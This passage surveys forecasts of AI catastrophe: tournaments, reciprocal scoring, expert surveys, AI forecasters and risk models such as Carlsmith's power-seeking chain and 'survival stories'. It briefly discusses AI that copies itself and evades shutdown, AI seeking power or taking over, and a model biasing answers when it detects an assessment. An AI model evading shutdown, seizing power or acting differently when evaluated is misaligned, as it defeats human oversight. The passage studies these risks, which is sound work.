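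Two findings support that explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The second finding is harder to explain in another way, but the first is weak evidence, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

### How the nearer forecasts turned out

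By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results, which show that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table lists the probability each group gave to the level AI reached.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
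|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI has since gone far beyond the Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used in 2014 as an example of a problem when nobody could predict the date of its solution. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof the next day. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance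 that summer that AI would solve one of those problems in 2026.

On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

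Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always forecasts no change will score well on such questions but will miss every catastrophe.

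Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Medians work because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. They can't correct a mistake that most people share, and nearly everyone underestimated AI.

### Does short-range accuracy identify the better long-range forecaster?

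The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose estimates for 2100 to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly been worried about AI, or mostly unworried, that might have been a reason to prefer their view.

This weakens the sceptics' common argument that the risk must be low because the best forecasters are the least worried. It also doesn't support the view that the risk is high. Experts forecast AI progress more accurately, but someone who correctly expected AI to win an Olympiad medal may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

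The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck in the scores shrinks correlations. Suppose real skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores over 38 questions, and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest the tournament could detect.

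Most participants in the tournament were good forecasters, so they may have been too similar in skill for the differences between them to show much effect. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but does little to predict which professional players will be stars, because nearly all of them are tall. Even if a strong correlation had appeared, the accurate forecasters could still have shared a mistake about 2100.

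More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Several more years of AI questions should show differences in the forecasters' accuracy more clearly than the 38 resolved so far, although none of them will measure the risk of extinction.

### Reciprocal scoring

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and few people will adjust a forecast today for the sake of a payment in 2100. Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In its basic form it works like this:

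1. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Each person studies the question and predicts the median answer of the other group.
3. The organiser compares each prediction with the other group's actual median, and pays more the closer it is.
4. The organiser takes the median of each group's predictions as that group's answer.

A forecaster who cannot talk to the other group has to work out what careful, well-paid people would conclude. Looking for the truth is supposed to be the easiest way to do this. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. The evidence is meant to give forecasters a common point of this kind.

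Karger and three colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in 2021. On questions that soon had answers, people working under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people rewarded under an ordinary scoring rule. The researchers then had separate groups of skilled forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the groups came to similar conclusions. The comparison with known answers is more valuable, because groups that agree about COVID-19 policies could all be wrong, particularly if they have read the same news.

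The main objection is that the method rewards people for agreeing. Suppose a forecaster privately puts the risk of extinction at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the forecaster expects a penalty of (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0324 for predicting 20% and none for predicting 2%. A person with unusual knowledge therefore does best by hiding it. The score also doesn't depend on the actual risk, so if everyone settles on 1% because it is a familiar small number, everyone gets a perfect score.

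The 2022 tournament reduced this problem by asking participants both what they believed and what they predicted others believed. Organisers compared the two and found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried the others were. But the payment applied only to the predictions, so it gave participants no direct reason to report their own beliefs carefully.

Participants who were best at predicting others' views also gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. This may only mean that most participants were sceptical, since people who hold the common view can guess it more easily. Some readers took it as a reason to trust the low probabilities.

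### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute followed up the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The study also bears on an explanation the blogger Scott Alexander offered that July. He suggested that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little.

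The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom the organisers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

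Forecasters were asked about an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. The organisers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

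Persuasion explained little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the obstacle either. That is moderate evidence against Alexander's suggestion, but it comes from only 22 people, whom the organisers had picked because they disagreed strongly. A less committed group might have moved further.

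The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said such a finding would worry them. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one.

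Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions on other popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would narrow it less. The two groups mostly had different cruxes. Concerned participants wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies or see an AI seeking power in harmful ways. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

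The two groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond humans in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed in general outlook, as sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly.

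When the organisers extended the period to 1,000 years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, the groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. People who gave similar totals may still have expected different outcomes, with one thinking mainly of extinction and another mainly of misery. But the forecasts do show that most sceptics were not dismissing the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance and a 25% chance in the same way.

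### Choosing questions that could change a mind

The search for cruxes depends on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. A forecaster estimates the chance that the possible crux happens, the chance of catastrophe if it does, and the chance of catastrophe if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues use these estimates to calculate a question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects the answer to change their belief.

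In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25%. A reassuring event has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A person whose numbers don't average out like this has made a mistake.

The logarithmic score shows how much this question is worth. An honest forecaster at 25% expects a score of 0.562, where lower is better. Learning the answer to the question would cut the expected score to 0.533. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would cut it to zero. The question is therefore worth about 5% as much as the oracle:

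(0.562 − 0.533) / 0.562 ≈ 0.05

For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a question with the same 20% chance of a "yes" might raise the estimate to 3.37% if the answer is "yes" or lower it to 0.41% if it is "no". By the same method, that question is worth about 9% as much as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth 5–10% as much as the oracle. Nobody knows what a good figure would be, though this one sounds low, because this was apparently the first project to measure AI questions in this way.

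A question can be informative to both people without bringing them together. For that, Rosenberg and colleagues use a second measure, the value of discrimination, which tracks the expected change in the gap between two people. Suppose a concerned person is at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, and they give the same probability to a possible crux. Each person's two conditional estimates must average out to that person's starting figure, so the gap must average out to 24 points. If the answer "yes" would narrow it, the answer "no" would widen it. (The exception is a question so powerful that the sceptic could end up the more worried of the two.)

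For the gap to narrow on average, the two must disagree about how likely the crux is to turn out each way. Suppose the concerned person thinks a dangerous finding is 60% likely, and would put the risk at 30% if it occurs and 17.5% if it doesn't. The sceptic thinks the finding is 10% likely, and would put the risk at 5.5% if it occurs and 0.5% if it doesn't. The gap will be 24.5 points if the finding occurs and 17 if it doesn't. An outsider who averages their two estimates would consider the finding 35% likely and expect a gap of about 19.6 points.

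Near-term questions did little to settle the argument about AI, partly because sceptics and concerned participants often expected similar things from the next few years. Events that both groups expected could not show which group was right. Events before 2030 on which their forecasts differ would be a better test, but people trying to settle the argument have found few so far.

Conditional forecasts also don't show what causes what. If forecasters think a recession is more likely when a certain party wins an election, they may believe that the party harms the economy, or that voters turn to it when the economy is already failing. Alexander uses a similar example to make this point, which matters because a government needs to know about causes when it chooses between policies.

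### The survey of AI researchers

Tournaments attract people who enjoy forecasting. Katja Grace and colleagues wanted the views of people building AI, so in 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Sarma and colleagues report that both medians had moved earlier since a similar survey in 2022. The median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, to 2116. Researchers had good reason to change their minds, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but a shift of 48 years in one year suggests that the earlier median was not a firm estimate.

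The wording of the question also affects the answer. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for a fixed number of years ahead. Sarma and colleagues find that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole change in the 2047 date, even though both formats should produce the same curve.

The survey also included questions on extinction. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other researchers answered a narrower version, in which the cause had to be people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to picture, as dividing the branches did in the experiment on why cars fail to start.

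About 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team invited took part. People who think about AI risk every day may be more likely to respond than people who find the subject silly, or less likely because they are too busy. If 40% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, the share among all invited researchers could range from 6% (0.15 × 40%), if no nonrespondents agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share lies between them. It does show that hundreds of working AI researchers take the danger seriously.

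### The panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the survey as a monthly record of what computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and the public expect from AI. In that first report, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was resolved in 2026. The forecast allowed for a result that early, but few of the experts can have expected one so soon.

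Asking the same people a question twice helps distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and the following spring. Respondents rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About three-quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

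The median expert in that wave gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). Their other answers put that in the late 2050s.

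The spring wave also shows how quickly forecasts of AI can go out of date. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The newest results on catastrophe come from a wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for two imagined worlds. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

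| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimated risk over the longer periods is therefore about five times higher if progress is rapid. Panellists explained that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, which makes sense, but the figures can't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Rapid progress might be more likely if governments are already racing and neglecting safety, and a slower pace would then remove only part of the danger.

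Respondents considered smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. People are more likely to learn from these forecasts, because there would be survivors to check them.

Combining the two columns into an overall risk requires the chance of rapid progress. The first report gave the panel's figure for this as 23% by 2030. However, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) pointed out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would *choose* "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, and that the rest will choose something slower, might think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute changed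 its wording after the criticism.

### AI systems as forecasters

People are no longer clearly the best short-range forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

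Metaculus has run a more direct contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots cannot copy them.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
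| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score comes from the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.25% lower. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Metaculus reports that nine did so in the spring.

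Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and that the superforecasters, who do better in teams, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. These are fair complaints about ForecastBench, and the institute acknowledges the age of its human baseline. But they don't apply to the Metaculus contest, which tests a current team of people each season.

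Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it could see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the ForecastBench forecasters that had answered enough market questions and found none that reliably beat the price. But the superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either, so the finding is better evidence of how good market prices are than of whether people or machines forecast better.

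The writer Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the scores support it.

All of these contests use questions that resolve soon. A typical one in the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first three months of the year. An AI can look up past deliveries, read the latest news and learn from thousands of similar questions. For extinction by AI, it has no base rate and has to rely on the same disputed arguments as everyone else. It has also learned from what people wrote, possibly including the surveys and tournaments it is being used to check, so an answer of 3% would not be independent support for the experts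 who said 3%.

AI forecasters have been particularly weak on the questions that matter most here. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Like people, they have also kept underestimating AI progress. Alexander reports that people at the institute expect the systems to improve gradually but think they are still behind the best superforecasters.

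That underestimation is not universal. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern among people known for predicting AI well, who succeeded mainly by taking steady technical trends seriously and were much worse at forecasting politics and culture. Whether an AI catastrophe happens depends on politics and culture as well as technical trends, since a government might stop a dangerous system that a laboratory builds on schedule.

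Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations over thousands of years, to test whether AI can judge the effects of such decisions. They can save a game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare how often each outcome follows with the AI's forecast. This lets them test forecasts about choices that weren't made in the original game. However, the game's rules are fixed, and its programmers defined every technology in advance.

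## Risk models and step-by-step calculations

Survey respondents usually give one probability for a whole catastrophe. Engineers who assess nuclear plants instead break an accident into smaller events, estimate the chance of each and combine the results. They call this probabilistic risk assessment, and several research groups are trying to adapt it to AI. The method is appealing because engineers can often find records of the smaller events even when the disaster has never happened.

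### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its operating theatre will lose both mains power and its backup generator. An engineer connects the causes with "and" gates, where every cause must occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough:

- The mains fails at some point in the year: 10%
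- The generator fails when needed, because it doesn't start (2%) *or* has no fuel (1%): 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%
- The mains *and* the generator fail: 10% × 3% = 0.3%

An event tree starts with a fault and follows what could happen next. For example, after the mains fails (10% a year), the generator either runs (97%) or doesn't (3%). If it doesn't, batteries either last until the mains returns (90%) or run out (10%). The probability of losing all power is 10% × 3% × 10%, or about 1 in 3,300 a year.

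Multiplying like this assumes that the generator and batteries are equally reliable whatever caused the outage. Suppose both are in the basement, and a flood with a 1 in 200 chance each year would disable them along with the mains. The overall risk is then about 1 in 190, nearly 18 times higher. When one event disables several systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. One happened in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

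### The Reactor Safety Study

Later that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people in a three-year study of one reactor in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania. Their event trees began with faults such as a broken cooling pipe, then branched according to whether the electricity, emergency cooling and containment worked. Their fault trees traced failures of each of those systems to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. The team then calculated where the wind would carry any radioactive material and how many people it would reach.

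Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. For 100 reactors, they estimated the annual chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at about 1 in a million. The study became famous for comparing this, in its summary, to the chance of a meteorite killing as many people.

Critics objected to the study, and the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group endorsed fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that their margins of error were "greatly understated". Its reasons included sparse data, weak statistics and the difficulty of accounting for common-cause failures. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement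 of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island ten weeks later partly vindicated Rasmussen's team. It involved a small leak and operators' mistakes, which the team had found contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators. The accident also raised doubts about the meltdown estimate. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. But one accident is weak evidence about a rate, and this one provides almost no evidence about the one in a million figure, because it caused no immediate deaths.

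Later experience worldwide is a better test of the study's estimate. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate the study estimated, although Chernobyl's design was very different from those of the reactors Rasmussen examined. Three of the five cores melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami flooded the backup power. The study was therefore more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk, and regulators have mostly used its methods that way since.

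### Why AI is a harder case

Engineers can list a reactor's parts and the conditions it should operate in, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for tasks its developers never considered. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Krystal Jackson and ten co-authors wrote after a workshop with 22 experts, gives further reasons why AI risks are hard to model. An AI system can produce a wrong answer that looks right, and its developers cannot easily see how it reached that answer. A new model can suddenly make an attack easier, so last year's failure rates may not apply. The harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and ordinary users do.

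In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees and event trees to map how a superintelligent AI might take over. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett think such trees may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve political and economic interactions as well as failed components. They recommend that companies combine several techniques, including the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates.

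Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a fuller adaptation in 2025. An assessor goes through a standard list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor considers how the system could cause harm by being good or bad at something. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would enable them. Finally, they place each risk in a band on a report card and record their assumptions and uncertainties.

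A systematic list makes it harder to examine only the dangers people already talk about. When there are no failure records, bands also reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure. But two assessors could put the same risk in different bands, and nobody has shown that the bands match how often harm occurs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper.

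### Estimating the damage from one kind of attack

Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much harm AI adds to a particular danger, such as cybercrime. They first choose representative combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. For each combination, they estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage they do if they succeed. Historical records provide a baseline for the risk without AI. Experts then judge how to adjust each estimate based on an AI system's scores on hacking tests.

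Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each attempt must succeed at four steps with a 50% chance of success at each, and a successful attack causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million, or $12.5 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, the expected damage rises to about $26 million. Small improvements at every step can therefore double the harm, even before AI attracts more criminals or lets them attack more often.

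Murray's team uses a range for each number instead of a single value. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the damage and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage. Analysts can also see which step limits attackers most and is therefore worth defending.

Most current models assume that the steps vary independently, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the values for different steps rise and fall together, the simulation underestimates the chance of very large losses. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, since 5 quantities form 10 pairs and 10 quantities form 45. The scenarios are also fixed, while real attackers and defenders adapt. Because analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, several workshop participants thought the totals should be treated as minimum estimates.

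Few people are experts on both AI and a particular danger, so Murray's team has also tried using language models in place of human experts. This is cheaper, but it means using AI systems to help assess how dangerous AI systems are. The workshop's participants worried that a capable model might give biased answers if it detected that it was being used in an assessment.

### Deciding when a risk crosses a limit

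Jackson and another group of colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk is high enough to require action, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network according to Bayes' theorem.

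A small network shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking ability. If it has the ability, the chance of a major attack is 10%, and if not, 1%, so the overall risk is 3.7%. Evaluators then run a test that a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 66%, and the risk of a major attack rises to 6.9%. If the government's limit is 5%, the company has to pause.

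Suppose the analysts had started with a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. After the same test result, the risk would be only 4%, and the company could go ahead. Beard and colleagues warn that starting estimates matter this much whenever evidence is sparse. A company and its regulator would therefore have reason to argue about them.

Bayesian networks can handle common causes, which makes them better suited to connected risks than simple fault trees. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them.

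### Breaking catastrophe into steps

Philosophers have used similar arithmetic for the much larger question of whether AI will end human control of the future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six claims that, if all true, would mean a catastrophe by 2070. It gives each claim a probability that assumes all the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
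| People can build, at a practical cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
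| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate had already varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

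Small changes to the probability of each step can change the total considerably because the probabilities are multiplied together. Lowering each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives a total of 1.8%, and raising each by 10 points gives 12%. Two people whose estimates differ by 20 points on each of those steps could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

The number of steps also affects the answer. If someone is reluctant to go above 90% for any claim about the future, multiplying six claims gives at most 53% and multiplying twelve gives at most 28%, even if the longer list describes the same event in more detail. Carlsmith discusses this bias and tried a version with three steps, which also gave about 5%. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he adjusted his numbers to be consistent across the versions. Merging steps can also mislead, because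 readers may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

Carlsmith also says the total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six claims were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Breaking survival into steps

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and consider how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

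- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these to succeed, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this using the estimates of several imaginary people.

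| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They argue that the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail, just to keep the risk down to 5%. They support this by describing problems with each route. For example, a ban would have to last for thousands of years while every country had a reason to break it, and oversight would have to keep working each time AI gained a new ability.

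The optimist's and the pessimist's chances of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. The paper describes this as the difference in their chances of survival, but those chances are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of only about three. The paper also gives a risk of 24% when every route has a 25% chance, but the correct figure is about 32%. Neither error affects the main argument, but both show that a chain of multiplied guesses is easy to misread.

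Carlsmith's calculation and the survival stories both multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold for disaster. In the first, a person judges how likely each step towards disaster is, and in the second, how likely each way of surviving is. Suppose a cautious person gives every speculative claim a 30% chance. If four such claims are steps towards disaster, the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If they are ways to survive, each fails 70% of the time and the risk is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The second answer is 30 times higher only because the question was put differently. Cappelen and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that sceptics have to defend a particular way of surviving. That is a fair rule for debate, but it isn't evidence that the higher number is more accurate.

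### Paths the calculation misses

In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, each prevented by the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a kind of oversight, but Dung argues that classifying a possibility isn't the same as taking it into account when choosing a number. If a fifth story called "anything else" were added, someone would still have to choose a number for it.

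Dung concludes that survival stories overestimate the risk, so they give an upper bound, while arguments like Carlsmith's leave out routes to disaster, so they give a lower bound. Researchers should use both, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their list of survival stories may be incomplete, but doubt that they have missed much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party from the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, which is usually good enough even though the list is incomplete. The comparison is too favourable to them because people have plenty of experience of others missing parties, but none of civilisations surviving superintelligent AI.

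These are also not strict mathematical bounds. If Carlsmith assigned 80% to a claim that should have had 20%, his "lower bound" could be well above the true risk. The two calculations also cover different events. Carlsmith considered the years to 2070 and only AI that seeks power, while Cappelen and colleagues considered thousands of years and included deliberate misuse. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but the two figures conflict only if they refer to the same event over the same period.

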